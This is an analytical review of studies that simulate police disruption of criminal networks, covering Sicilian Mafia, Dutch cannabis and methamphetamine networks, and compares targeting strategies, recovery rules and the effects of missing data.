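In one set of simulations, Agreste and colleagues ranked people once and removed the top group all at once. Removing under 5% of people by degree destroyed the largest component of the phone network, while choosing them by betweenness or closeness took 15–20%. The crime network's largest component shrank only in proportion to the number of people removed, whichever measure they used. Removing the top 5% shrank it by 4.76%, which is almost exactly the share of the five people arrested, so their removal cut off nobody else.

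How ties are defined explains most of this. When ten people commit a crime together, each gets a tie to the other nine, so arresting any one of them leaves the rest directly connected. Several such crimes with overlapping members produce a network with almost no brokers. A phone hub may call fifty people who never call each other, so his arrest disconnects many of them. The Montagna meetings network falls between the two, because most of its meetings about particular crimes involved only two people, while the clans' organisational meetings involved more.

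People who lose touch in a phone network may still see each other every day. Agreste and colleagues found that only seven of the 2,596 pairs with a tie in the crime network also had a recorded phone tie. Arresting the phone hubs would therefore disrupt calls that the offenders mostly did not use to reach one another directly. Some of those calls may still have mattered, because the offenders relied on intermediaries without criminal records, but the collapse of the phone network is weak evidence about whether the syndicate could go on committing crimes.

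The crime network has the opposite weakness. Two men who robbed a warehouse together in the first year still have a tie in the tenth, even if they have since fallen out. Combining ten years of offences makes the network look denser, and so more robust, than it was on any given day. A joint offence is also stronger evidence that two people once worked together than that one can now pass the other a message.

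### Where the bosses are

Agreste and colleagues conclude that the leaders were not the most central people and often avoided the phone. Their evidence is somewhat inconsistent. In the introduction they write that leaders had the lowest degree in the crime network, but later they place all the leaders in the highest-degree class. Their explanation there, that leaders deal with only a handful of associates, fits the introduction better. The network diagram also shows the five bosses with few ties, placed between two clusters.

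Six people in the crime network were missing from the phone network. The paper treats this as a sign that high-ranking criminals avoided phones, but it also says that police never tapped these six. According to its lists, one was a lieutenant and none was among the five bosses.

The Montagna data support the general point better. Ficara and colleagues counted four bosses and 12 caporegimes in the meetings network, but no bosses and only seven caporegimes in the phone network. Police who relied on wiretaps could not have targeted any of the four bosses. But bosses are not always marginal in the networks where they appear. In *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, one Montagna boss has the second-highest degree and betweenness. This fits the court's account that the boss who settled the quarrel attended every organisational meeting, since each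 meeting gave him a tie to everyone there.

### Raids against single arrests

Police usually arrest several Mafia members together, often by raiding a meeting, so it matters whether raids do more damage than single arrests. Cavallaro and colleagues found no significant difference, except when targets were chosen by Katz centrality. They called this counterintuitive and attributed it to their data, which had no information on how the clans restored communication after arrests.

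In a simulation where the survivors never respond, removing the same five people leaves the same network, whatever the order and whether the arrests take one night or five years. A raid can differ from a series of arrests only if different people are removed, which happens when the simulation ranks everyone again after each arrest. Re-ranking helps because the people with the highest scores are often redundant targets, as X and a hub are in the network of nine.

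Agreste and colleagues reported that removing the top 5% of the crime network one by one shrank its largest component by up to 65%, against 4.76% when all were removed at once. The 65% figure is impossible for the network they describe. Five arrests can remove at most 505 ties, which leaves at least 2,091 among the other 99 people. If the largest component had shrunk by 65%, to 36 people, those 99 could have at most 1,611 ties (two groups of 36 and one of 27, with everyone in each group tied to everyone else). The figure is therefore not evidence for arresting people one at a time.

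A better comparison is between ways of choosing whom to arrest in a raid. Jia and colleagues removed one to four people at a time from the merged Montagna network. One method removed those with the highest betweenness, and the other, a greedy search, tried every possible combination and removed the one that shrank the largest component most. The scores below are the average size of the largest component over the first 20% of removals, so lower is better.

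| People per raid | Chosen by betweenness | Chosen by greedy search | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.257 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.235 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.206 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.183 | 17% |

The rows are not comparable with each other, because larger raids give fewer measurements and the first measurement comes after more arrests. Within each row, searching for the best set of people to arrest works better than arresting those at the top of a ranked list, and the gain is much larger when a raid takes more than one person. The search takes a lot of computation, since there are 12.8 million ways to choose four people from 134, but Jia and colleagues got similar results by searching only among people who ranked high on degree or betweenness or whose removal would split a component.

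### Searching for cheaper targets

*Efficient Disruption* aims to keep down the cost of the arrests as well as break up the network. Its genetic algorithm starts with 500 candidate sets of people to arrest, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them over 500 generations. One version scores each set on how far it shrinks the largest component and how close its members are to a police headquarters, weighted equally. The other looks for sets that no alternative beats on both measures.

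With few arrests, choosing targets by betweenness broke up the network more than either version of the algorithm did. This is not surprising, since the algorithm also had to limit travel. With more arrests, the methods' results became similar. The simulation placed both suspects and headquarters at random points on a map, so it shows that the method can balance two goals but not how much travel it would save the Carabinieri in Sicily.

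The study's most useful result is a comparison with the arrests that police actually made. Removing the 41 people whom police had arrested shrank the largest component to 9.3% of its original size, averaged over the two networks. Removing 41 people chosen by betweenness shrank it to 4.1%, and removing 41 chosen by the algorithm shrank it to about 5%. The original components had about 86 people, so the largest group left would have had about eight people after the real arrests and three or four after the best-targeted ones. The difference is only a few people, even though police had to choose people they had evidence against. Targeting seems to matter most when police can make only a few arrests.

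### Missing people and wrong ties

All these results assume that the file shows the true network. *Garbage in Garbage out* tested what happens when it does not, using four networks: a London gang, a New York cocaine ring, the Madrid train bombers and an 'Ndrangheta group of 139 people. The study treated each recorded network as the true one, then had simulated police choose targets from a damaged copy by nine methods, including degree and betweenness.

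The score is the area under a curve that plots the size of the largest component against the share of people arrested. Lower scores mean faster collapse, and a network whose largest component lost only the arrested people would score 0.5. With complete data, the methods averaged 0.108 on the cocaine ring and 0.332 on the 'Ndrangheta group.

The simulations of missing people randomly deleted a share of members from the copy, 1,000 times for each method and level of completeness. Scores got worse almost linearly as more people went missing. In the 'Ndrangheta group, each 10 percentage points of missing members added about 0.07 to the score. With 20% missing, the average rises from 0.33 to about 0.47, so the targeted arrests barely cut off anyone except the people arrested. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because police cannot arrest people they do not know about.

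Wrong ties did much less harm. When the researchers added, deleted or moved ties in the copy, one wrong tie per person made almost no difference. Two per person raised the cocaine ring's score by about 0.06 and the London gang's by less than 0.01.

The network of nine shows why. Suppose the file wrongly ties X to A2 instead of A1. X still has the highest betweenness, police still arrest him, and the real network still splits in two. If X is missing from the file, police see two unconnected groups of four in which everyone has three ties and a betweenness of zero. They have no reason to arrest A1 and B1 rather than anyone else, or to suspect that the groups work together.

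The Montagna networks have plenty of both faults. Jia and colleagues found contradictory counts of contacts for 29 pairs in the meetings data and 22 in the phone data, and kept the larger number each time. The missing people are a more serious problem. The two networks include 154 people between them, and each is missing about a third of these, well above the 20% that did so much damage in the simulations. Not everyone on the list was a criminal, and some of the missing people would not have mattered. But real gaps are not random. If bosses stay off the phone, a wiretap network may be a worse guide to targets than a random sample of the same size.

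### Members who can stand in for one another

Even a complete file may offer few good targets, because some members have much the same ties as others. *Zero-inflated stochastic block modeling of efficiency-security tradeoffs in weighted criminal networks* (2024) presents a way to find such members and applies it to records of who attended which summits in a Mafia organisation. A block model sorts people into groups so that everyone in a group has a similar pattern of ties to every other group. In the network of nine, A2, A3 and A4 would form one group.

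This version also tries to separate pairs who happen not to have met from pairs who avoid meeting. For each pair of groups it assumes that a share π of pairs have no contact at all, while the rest meet at random with an average of λ meetings:

probability of no meetings = π + (1 − π)e^(−λ)

If λ is 2, chance alone would leave about 14% of pairs without a joint meeting. If 60% have none, π must be about 0.54, and the model treats this excess as a sign of security. With these estimates, the researchers found structures in the Mafia data that earlier analyses had missed. However, a zero can also mean that police did not see a meeting, and the calculation gives the same π in either case.

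Police could use the groups to identify members who are interchangeable and so make poor targets. But the model cannot determine whether people with similar ties also have similar skills, so it could group a lone chemist with interchangeable couriers.

A stand-in protects the network only if he can take over from the person arrested, which none of these simulations allow. Cavallaro and colleagues write in their preprint that police could "virtually neutralize" the clans' internal communication by jailing their trusted intermediaries. That would happen only if the people those intermediaries connected did not then contact each other directly. They also note that criminal groups often find replacements among relatives and friends, and in the meetings network about two thirds of the pairs of people who shared a contact had themselves met.

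An arrest can also make survivors suspect an informer or fear that police are watching them, which Ficara and colleagues say may break more ties than the arrest itself. Jia and colleagues expect rebuilding to be slow because a new go-between needs the trust of all the groups he connects. But Agreste and colleagues, who worked from court documents, describe Mafia groups that adapt instantly by choosing new bosses or suspending their crimes. Deciding between these accounts requires data or models in which members can act after an arrest, as they do in simulations of Dutch cannabis growers. In the Mafia simulations, survivors lose only their ties to the people arrested and form no new ones.

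## Dutch cannabis growers: simulated arrests when members are replaced

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated removing people from a network of Dutch cannabis growers. Unlike the Mafia simulations, theirs let the remaining members find replacements, and they found that such a network might even become "stronger" after a targeted attack. A 2017 study that also allowed replacements found that removing brokers dismantled a methamphetamine network in the fewest steps. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the rules each simulation set for recovery.

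### Four years of police intelligence

Duijn and colleagues combined two sets of records from one Dutch region, both covering January 2008 to January 2012. According to Public Safety Canada's research summary *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), one set, from a police intelligence unit, contained informants' reports and material from closed organised crime cases, and the other contained arrest records. Two people had a tie if they had been active in crime together or police had arrested them together.

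The combined network covered several criminal markets, but the researchers kept only the 793 people involved in growing cannabis, about eight times as many as in either Montagna network. These people are probably better understood as a regional industry than as a gang. A grower who loses his electrician can look for another among people who work for other growers, and even among those the researchers removed because they worked in other markets. *From Data to Disruption* similarly describes Dutch criminal partnerships as small groups embedded in a larger "small-world" network (one with tight clusters but short paths between them), and links this structure to their resilience.

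As in the crime network from northern Sicily, brokers in this network are hard to spot among people arrested together, and some ties may have ended years earlier. But informants can report on people who never use the phone, whom a wiretap network would leave out.

### The jobs involved in growing cannabis

Duijn and colleagues described the business as a value chain, the sequence of steps that turns cuttings and money into a product for sale. *Drug supply networks* lists the 21 roles they used, grouped here by stage.

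| Stage | Roles |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Coordinator |
| Setting up | Financing; arranging a location; arranging fake owners; acting as the fake owner of a house or company; building the plantation; manipulating the electricity supply |
| Growing | Supplying cuttings; supplying other growing materials; owning a growshop; tending the plants; guarding the plantation |
| Harvest | Cutting the tops; supervising the cutters; drying; adding weight; disposing of waste |
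| Sale | Arranging storage; transport; selling to coffee shops; international trade |

The study treated common, well-connected roles, such as cutting or drying plants, as easy to replace because many people can do them. It identified three kinds of people as vulnerable targets: coordinators, who organise the whole process; growshop owners, who run the shops that sell growing equipment; and specialists, such as those who manipulate the electricity supply. The work of coordinators and growshop owners links people at different stages of the chain.

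As in the Montagna simulations, police can choose targets by their position in the network or by their role. Criminologists call these social capital and human capital. The two can coincide, since a coordinator's job usually gives him many contacts.

### Five strategies and three recovery rules

The simulation compared five ways of choosing whom to remove:

- hubs, ranked by degree
- brokers, ranked by betweenness
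- people in key roles
- people chosen by a combination of role and degree
- people chosen at random

After a removal, the missing person's contacts searched for a replacement through their social network. *The Paradox of Intervention* describes the three rules for choosing among candidates: picking at random, preferring people who were close in the network, or preferring people with many ties.

Each rule implies a different kind of recovery. Choosing close candidates fits Cavallaro and colleagues' point that criminal groups often find replacements among relatives and friends. Choosing candidates by degree should build up new hubs, because it favors those whom many people already know. Choosing at random should sometimes connect people from distant parts of the industry, and a few such ties can shorten many paths.

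Duijn and colleagues tracked efficiency and density. Efficiency, like the global efficiency used for the Montagna networks, is high when members can reach each other in few steps. The researchers interpreted density as exposure to the police.

The study simulated five arrest strategies under three recovery rules, and none of the strategies disrupted the network effectively. Summaries of the study differ on how often the arrests made the network more efficient. Public Safety Canada reports that efficiency rose "in some cases", while *Drug supply networks* reports without qualification that networks became more efficient after attacks. It also reports that removing people by role increased density. Some roles, such as coordinator and international trader, were more visible and therefore more vulnerable.

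### How an arrest can make a network more efficient

Public Safety Canada attributes the gain to the original network having been inefficient, because nothing had forced it to change, and to the arrests making it reorganise more productively. That is a reasonable account of how people behave under pressure, but the simulation can produce the same gain without anyone trying to work better.

In the network of nine, for example, X links two groups of four through A1 and B1. If police arrest X and A3 takes over his job, only B1 has to form a new tie to A3, because A1 already has one. The table compares this with other outcomes.

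| Situation | Members | Ties | Density | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any arrest | 9 | 14 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| X arrested, no replacement | 8 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| X arrested, an outsider takes his exact place | 9 | 14 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| X arrested, A3 takes over | 8 | 13 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary member arrested, no replacement | 8 | 11 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

When A3 takes over, the network becomes more efficient than it was before the arrest, because messages between the groups no longer have to go through X. An outsider who copies X's ties exactly only restores the earlier efficiency. In the cannabis simulation, replacements could come from inside or outside the network.

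*The Paradox of Intervention* regards shorter paths as the expected result of these recovery rules, because the rules keep the network connected and tend to link people who were further apart. The finding therefore follows partly from the method. If survivors always find a replacement, often someone already in the network, repeated arrests will tend to remove intermediaries and add shortcuts.

In the last row of the table, arresting an ordinary member raises efficiency slightly, from 0.604 to 0.613, even though nobody replaces him. This happens because efficiency is an average over the remaining pairs, and he was far from everyone in the other group. Duijn and colleagues measured how easily members could reach each other, so a rise in efficiency does not show that the network would have grown more cannabis.

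However, the effect doesn't depend entirely on rules that researchers made up. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* used a street gang's records to estimate how its members formed ties, then simulated nine kinds of disruption and five recovery scenarios. Removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage, but the networks became more compact over time. A gang is a different sort of network from a cannabis industry, so the study supports the general pattern more than the figures for any particular strategy.

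### Greater exposure and the case for persistence

The efficiency-security trade-off applies to these new ties too. Once A3 knows B1, an officer who follows A3 or gets hold of his phone can find the other group.

Duijn and colleagues concluded that police should intervene early, before a network has organised itself for maximum resilience, and keep intervening, because disruption requires "a long-term consistent intervening effort". The first arrests may make the network more efficient, but they also make it more visible. Police can then identify and arrest the people who replace its central members, and the researchers expected the structure to weaken eventually.

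The timing of arrests matters because the police's information goes out of date. In the network of nine, arresting A1 on the same night as X leaves only nine pairs connected. If police wait until A3 has taken over and then arrest A1 based on the old chart, all 21 pairs among the remaining seven members stay connected. To leave only nine pairs connected, they would have to notice that A3 has taken over and arrest him instead.

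*Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a network drawn from Brazilian Federal Police intelligence, makes a similar point in general terms. A network takes some characteristic time, τ, to settle after an attack. If police can make their next arrests before then, they can treat the network as static, and simulations without recovery become a fair guide. The study had only a single snapshot of the network, which isn't enough to estimate τ. This time could be days after the arrest of a courier and years after the arrest of a trusted importer.

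The advice to persist follows fairly directly from the simulation, as long as police can spot the replacements. The advice to intervene early has weaker support, because the Dutch records were pooled over four years into one network, which can't show whether young rings respond differently from old ones. A new ring plausibly has fewer potential replacements, but police are also least likely to know about it.

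### Brokers, money and precursor chemicals

David Bright, an Australian criminologist, had a more favourable view of targeting before he added replacements. In *Six Degrees*, a presentation, Bright (2012) reported a simulation he ran with Catherine Greenhill and Natalya Levenkova on a methamphetamine network. They removed people by degree, by the importance of their role, by a mix of the two, or at random. Removing people by degree or by the mix was relatively effective, but removing them by role alone was relatively ineffective, even though one of the two outcome measures took account of how important the remaining people were. Bright listed the lack of adaptation as a limitation and called the simulation "too simplistic".

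*Dismantling and disrupting criminal networks* (Bright, Greenhill and colleagues, 2015) described simulations that replaced arrested members, using data on members' skills and resources from criminal justice files. The planned measures included fragmentation, the key expertise left in the network and the flow of resources through it. Some simulated interventions, such as arresting people with low degree and betweenness, were expected to fail, which makes them a useful check on whether the model distinguishes good targets from bad ones.

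Bright, Greenhill and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations*, then compared five interventions with random arrests. Three chose targets by position:

- members with the highest betweenness
- members with the highest degree
- members of a cut-set, a group whose removal splits the network

Of the other two, one targeted members who held money and one targeted members who held precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. The researchers ran all the simulations with and without adaptation.

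Removing brokers disrupted the network in the fewest steps, and the result was relatively consistent across repeated simulations. Targeting people with money came second and was also fairly consistent. Simulations with recovery need repeating because chance affects which new ties form. A strategy that works well only on average could therefore still fail in any one case.

### The same arrest under different rules

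The 2017 study let a network recover under much stricter conditions than the cannabis study did. Dietzenbacher (2022), in *Criminal Network Disruption*, a master's thesis that reused its method, sets out the steps:

1. Remove the chosen member and check whether each separate group still has every resource the business needs.
2. If a group lacks something, look for people elsewhere in the network who have it.
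3. Choose whoever was closest to the arrested member, and break any draw at random.
4. Give each of the arrested member's contacts a 50% chance of forming a tie to the replacement.
5. If the group still lacks a resource, delete everyone in it.

The simulation ends when no working group is left. The 50% chance accounts for people who will not risk a new contact just after an arrest. Bright and colleagues ruled out replacements from outside for the same reason.

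In the network of nine, the result of X's arrest then depends partly on who else has money. If nobody does, both groups fail and the simulation ends after one arrest. If each group has another member with money, nobody looks for a replacement, and two working rings remain. If A3 is the only other member with money, group A can carry on, but group B needs A3 and survives only if B1 forms the tie. Half the time B1 does, and the groups reunite in a network that is more efficient than before, as in the cannabis study. Otherwise, group B disappears.

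| | Cannabis study (2014) | Methamphetamine study (2017) | Synthetic drug thesis (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 793 people in police intelligence and arrest records | Network from criminal justice files | 70 people in police registrations |
| When survivors seek a replacement | After a member's removal | When a group lacks a resource | When a group lacks a resource |
| Where they look | Inside and outside the network | Inside only | Inside only |
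| Chief measures | Efficiency and density | Steps until disruption | Steps, fragmentation, efficiency and density |
| Result | No strategy effective; efficiency sometimes rose | Removing brokers quickest | Removing brokers quickest; efficiency fell |

The conclusions of the first two studies are therefore compatible. Bright and colleagues ranked strategies by speed in a simulation where no one can join and each step removes at least one person, so even random arrests would eventually break up the network. Duijn and colleagues asked whether arrests left the network worse connected than before, and often they did not, because replacements were always available. A strategy can be the fastest of six and still achieve little against a network that keeps recruiting.

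The cannabis and methamphetamine studies disagree about what happens to efficiency. According to Dietzenbacher, the methamphetamine network became less centralised and less efficient after interventions, while the cannabis network at first became denser and more efficient. Dietzenbacher's own study helps explain the difference. It applied the measures from the cannabis study under the recovery rules from the methamphetamine study, and efficiency fell, most steeply when the simulation removed brokers. This suggests that the recovery rule matters more than the choice of measure, although Dietzenbacher's network was also far smaller than the Dutch cannabis network and came from a different drug market.

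Neither rule describes real offenders well. The cannabis simulation makes recovery too easy if replacements are hard to trust, and the methamphetamine simulation makes it too hard if a ring can recruit from outside. Both also assume that the remaining members otherwise behave as before. In later work described in the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), their relationships shift when authorities intervene.

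### Two people with equipment

Dietzenbacher's data show how much these results can depend on a few people. The Dutch police supplied records of 11,781 individuals, with a tie between any two who appeared in the same registration. These formed 4,307 separate networks, and Dietzenbacher chose a 70-person network whose members seemed to be mainly involved in synthetic drugs. Each member got resources based on the role officers had recorded for them, so a laboratory technician, for example, supplied skills and drugs.

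| Resource | People who held it |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 30 |
| Money | 24 |
| Labour | 20 |
| Violence or weapons | 19 |
| Information | 14 |
| Skills or knowledge | 10 |
| Precursors | 4 |
| Premises | 4 |
| Equipment | 2 |
| None | 20 |

A group needed all nine resources to stay in business, and only two people had equipment, so the network could never contain more than two working groups. Arresting those two people would have ended the simulation, but none of the five strategies in the study targeted them. Three strategies selected people by degree, betweenness or closeness, and the other two targeted well-placed people with information or with skills. Removing brokers was the quickest of the five, but arresting the two people with equipment would have been quicker. Dietzenbacher evidently saw this problem, because an appendix repeats the simulations without equipment.

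Only two people were recorded as owning a pill press, but that does not mean police should target them. A ring can buy another press, and officers may rarely have recorded that role. Twenty people had no resource, and some may not have been offenders, since "victim" was one of the recorded roles. A victim could not replace an arrested member but could still lie on the paths between other people and so affect who counted as a broker.

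The scarcest resource also differs between networks. In Dietzenbacher's network, 24 people had money and only four had precursors, so those four look like better targets. In the methamphetamine study, targeting money was more effective than targeting precursors.

### What makes a member hard to replace

A rare skill makes someone harder to replace only if the people who need it can't reach anyone else who has it. Suppose A4 and B4 are the only forgers in the network of nine. If police arrest A4, A1 can still reach B4 in three steps, through X and B1. If they also arrest X, group A has no forger and no way to reach one, even though B4 is still free. This may be why targeting by role alone did badly in Bright's early simulation and targeting by a mix of role and degree did well. Dietzenbacher also cites a review by Bright and Whelan, which found that combining role and position worked better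 than using either alone.

Researchers disagree somewhat over how much skills matter compared with position. In *Opportunistic Organization of Illicit Supply Chains* (2025), van der Zwet, Barros, Sloot and colleagues interpret the Dutch cannabis work as showing that people with specific skills are more pivotal to resilience than people in central positions. They explain that a network can replace its central leaders and may coordinate better as a result. Yet in the 2014 simulation, targeting roles did not work either. Perhaps the best reading is that losing a specialist harms a cannabis network more than losing a leader, but neither loss is enough to stop an industry of 793 people.

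Handling money seems to make people both important and central. *Drug supply networks* reports a study of 1,696 people by Malm and Bichler in which those in financial roles, along with some in transport and supply, had the highest degree and betweenness. In another of their studies, money launderers had higher betweenness than others. Among the 110 people in the Montreal ring, Morselli and Giguère found that financiers who did no trafficking were more important than the traffickers. If the methamphetamine network was similar, targeting money may have worked partly because it picked out brokers, so the two best strategies in that study may have selected many of the same people.

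Precursors are different because access to them depends on a supplier outside the ring. Someone who can obtain a controlled chemical may have a low degree and a single useful contact, and nobody else may know who that contact is. A cannabis grower's electrician can also be hard to replace if few electricians will work for criminals and keep quiet about it, even though the skill is common in the legal economy.

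Trust is probably the hardest of these things to replace quickly. Bright's presentation quotes Hawley (2002), who says that only a limited number of people in drug importation have both the criminal contacts and the trust needed to bring together suppliers, investors and customers. *Detecting and disrupting criminal networks* (Duijn, 2016) traces criminal networks back to neighbourhoods, schools and pubs, where people from different backgrounds come to trust one another. A replacement found there may already be a friend of the person who needs him, which would make recovery quick. There is no such pool of candidates to replace a go-between who links strangers in two countries. None of these simulations requires time or trust to form a tie, so a new contact with a foreign supplier forms as readily as one with a neighbour.

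People can also change jobs, which the fixed lists of resources don't allow. Van der Zwet and colleagues distinguish structural adaptation, where members change whom they deal with, from functional adaptation, where members take on new roles or the group moves into another business. They cite Bright and Delaney's study of a growing drug network, in which new recruits took on logistical work and others switched roles to cover a shortage in manufacturing. The group also moved production to safer places after police action. A simulation that deletes any group without a cook would have counted that network as finished, even though someone in it could have learned the job.

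## Drug networks whose members respond to risk: newer simulations

In the cannabis and methamphetamine simulations, the remaining members replaced an arrested member by fixed rules and otherwise carried on as before. Real offenders might also drop a contact who attracts attention, lie low for a while or give up crime. Several newer simulations let members make some of these choices. An arrested broker's place may then stay empty because nobody wants it, even if somebody could fill it.

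### Whether crime pays for each member

Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The paradox of intervention*, simulated people who repeatedly decide whether to take part in crime and whom to have ties with. Each person has one role, such as production, distribution or management, and a criminal business needs someone in every role. In the model, a possible organisation is any complete set of roles that a person can put together from his contacts and their contacts.

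Someone who chooses crime gains b for each possible organisation in which everyone else has chosen crime too. He also pays c for every possible organisation, whether or not the others take part, because having more potential partners makes him more visible:

payoff from crime = b × (organisations in which everyone is criminal) − c × (all possible organisations)

Staying out of crime has a net payoff of zero, so crime is worthwhile when the share of a person's possible organisations that are fully criminal is higher than c/b.

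Suppose that b is 1, c is 0.5, and a distributor could belong to four organisations. If everyone in three of them is criminal, crime pays him 3 − 2 = 1. If everyone in only one of them is criminal, it pays 1 − 2 = −1. He doesn't always take the better option. The probability of switching to a new choice is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain/ε))

where ε, the decision error, measures how often people choose badly. With ε at 1, the distributor would turn to crime 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

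Members decide about ties in the same way. A member considers another person at random, and adds a tie or drops the existing one if the change seems worth it. For example, a new contact might give the distributor two more possible organisations. If one of them is fully criminal, he gains 1 and loses 1, so he is indifferent. If neither is, he only loses 1 and will probably refuse the tie. The other person does not have to agree, so these rules leave out the slow building of trust that may make a real go-between hard to replace.

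People who stay out of crime get a payoff of zero whatever ties they have, so they add and drop ties at random and end up with about half of all possible ties. Criminals have a reason to be selective, which affects how the simulated network responds to arrests.

### Fitting the model to police files

The Dutch National Police supplied intelligence from 2009 to 2023, including surveillance, wiretaps and informants' reports. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees used only people who appeared in several independent sources. They also removed everyone whose role was unknown, which cut the data from 8,995 entries to 603. The resulting network has 295 people and 603 ties, an average of about four ties per person, and a density of 0.014. It contains 20 roles, and some people held as many as nine.

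Requiring several sources makes the data on each remaining person more reliable, but it leaves 93% of the entries out of the network. *Garbage in Garbage out* found in its tests that missing people harmed the choice of targets much more than wrong ties did. The people whose role police never worked out may include the most careful members, whose behaviour matters most to a study of secrecy.

The researchers then looked for the values of ε and c/b that made the simulation most like the police network. They used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse answer early on so that it doesn't get stuck. It ran 32 separate searches of 500 rounds each and scored every candidate on two differences:

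- the gap between the share of criminals in the simulation and in the data, where they assumed that everyone was a criminal
- the average squared difference between the two networks over every possible tie

The police network is so sparse that a simulated network with no ties gets a better score for ties than one with the right density but ties in the wrong places. The first disagrees with the police network on 1.4% of pairs, and the second on about 2.7%. Unless the researchers averaged many simulated networks before comparing them with the police network, the score could favour settings that produce too few ties.

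They also write that a mismatch need not count against the model, because it could reveal gaps in the police data. That may be true, but if a bad match would not have refuted the model, a good match is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The search also adjusted only two numbers. A close fit would show that the model can produce a network like the Dutch one, but models with different rules might produce one too.

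### Arrests, reintegration and informants

Each simulation ran for 1,000 steps so the network could settle. The simulated authorities then intervened 1, 5, 10 or 20 times, and the simulation ran for another 1,000 steps. They chose people by degree, betweenness or closeness, or because most of the person's contacts had different roles from that person. *The paradox of intervention* compared three things that could happen to the chosen person.

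| Intervention | Ties | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Loses all of them | Unchanged |
| Reintegration | Gains new ties to people chosen at random | Unchanged |
| Cooperation, as with an informant | Unchanged | Changes from criminal to non-criminal |

Arresting brokers lowered crime at first, but the effect faded. The simulation's rules could explain why. When a broker loses his ties, the people he connected can form fewer organisations and lose the income from them. They can later form ties with contacts of their contacts, and as more complete sets of roles become available, crime becomes profitable again.

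Arrests also broke the network into pieces, while the ties that remained active became stronger. The researchers' university, the University of Amsterdam, describes the survivors as reorganising into smaller, more specialised groups. Failed interventions often produced a temporary surge in activity before it returned to its earlier level.

Reintegration had mixed results. Extra ties could help criminals coordinate, but they could also destabilise the network. Both are possible under the payoff rule, because a new tie to someone surrounded by active criminals adds organisations that raise a person's payoff, whereas a tie to someone surrounded by people who have given up crime adds organisations that only lower it. A rehabilitation scheme in this model might therefore help or harm depending on whom the person meets, which seems realistic. But the model gives reintegrated people no job, income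 or other reason to stop offending, so it is a poor test of real schemes.

For each case, the study measured an intervention's effect as the largest rise or fall in the crime rate afterwards, whichever was bigger, relative to the average rate before it. This measure detects dangerous short surges that an average would hide, but it also picks up noise. If 30 people each chose crime at random half the time, the most extreme of 1,000 independent readings would be roughly 30 percentage points from the average, even without an intervention. The measure therefore needs many repeated runs to distinguish a surge from chance.

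### Criminal opacity amplification

The study claims that an intervention can increase criminal activity while making the network harder to see, which van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees call "criminal opacity amplification". Police who judged success by the number of ties on file would conclude that the arrests had worked, even though more people were committing crimes.

The payoff rule makes this combination fairly easy to produce. People outside crime keep ties at random, but once they turn to crime, each tie to an unreliable partner lowers their payoff, so they drop some contacts. If an intervention leads more people to choose crime, the number of ties can fall for that reason alone.

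It is less obvious why an arrest would lead more people to choose crime. The increase may be partly because the model counts choices rather than completed crimes. Suppose that, in the network of nine, X is the only distributor and each group of four contains producers and managers. Everyone can reach X directly or through one contact, so everyone has at least one possible organisation. Suppose also that the downsides of crime are great enough that only two of the nine choose it.

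Police now arrest X, the only person who can distribute. The other eight cannot form an organisation, so they have nothing to gain or lose from crime. The switching rule therefore gives each of them a 50% chance of changing his mind every time he reconsiders. On average, four of the eight will count as criminals, up from two of nine, although none of them can complete a business.

The published simulations have several people in each role, so this is an extreme case. But the same thing would happen to any fragment that lost its last distributor, and arrests are designed to create such fragments. Counting only people who belong to a working organisation would show how much of the amplification is real. Eight people with no distributor are a much smaller problem for police than eight dealers who have one.

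"Harder to see" here means only having fewer ties, because there are no simulated police who watch the network and miss things. Real offenders can hide without giving up contacts, as those who moved their conversations to the encrypted phone service EncroChat tried to do. They can also have fewer ties simply because they are doing less business together.

According to the University of Amsterdam, the model reproduced the patterns in the intelligence data, in which networks under pressure become less visible while preserving their coordination. But the model was fitted to a network that pools 15 years of records, which cannot show what changed after a particular arrest. Opacity amplification is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about real networks. Researchers could test it by comparing drug prices or seizures with the number of ties in police files, before and after a series of arrests.

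### A population of thirty

By default, the researchers simulated 30 people, with ten in each of three roles. They also tried 30 people in four roles, and the responses to interventions followed a similar pattern. This is some evidence that the results do not depend on having exactly three roles, but the simulated populations are much smaller and simpler than the Dutch network.

Members look for new partners among their contacts' contacts, so replacements are easier to find in a small simulated network than in a large one with the same number of ties per person. A person with four ties, each leading to three new people, can reach up to 16 others in two steps. That is more than half of a population of 30 but only about 5% of the 295 people in the police data.

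It also affects a rule meant to represent caution. Before the interventions, members could form ties with anyone. Afterwards, they could consider only their contacts and their contacts' contacts, because the researchers assumed that arrests make offenders more careful. This restricts almost nothing in a well-connected group of 30, but it would rule out nearly everyone in a sparse network of 295. Because the restriction begins with the arrests, a fair test of the arrests needs a comparison run with the restriction but no arrests.

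Twenty interventions in a population of 30 could also reach two thirds of the members, which few police forces could manage. With ten people in every role, nobody is hard to replace, so the model cannot show whether arresting the only person with a rare skill would have a lasting effect. In Dietzenbacher's 70-person synthetic drug network, only two people had equipment, and the Dutch police data have 20 roles and people who hold several at once. The model also leaves out the opportunism of criminals who take whatever work or partners come up. Van der Zwet and colleagues built a simulation of illicit supply chains around this behaviour.

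### The same crackdown with fixed ties

The Amsterdam researchers had already studied a simpler version of the model in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024). In that version, people could choose crime but could not change their ties. The researchers found that an established criminal market is much harder to end than to prevent. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on where it started as well as on present conditions.

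The simplest case has a very large population, three equally common roles, and ties between everyone. If x is the share of people who have chosen crime, a potential criminal finds willing partners for the other two roles with probability x². The share of people who choose crime is stable when

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x² − c/b)/ε))

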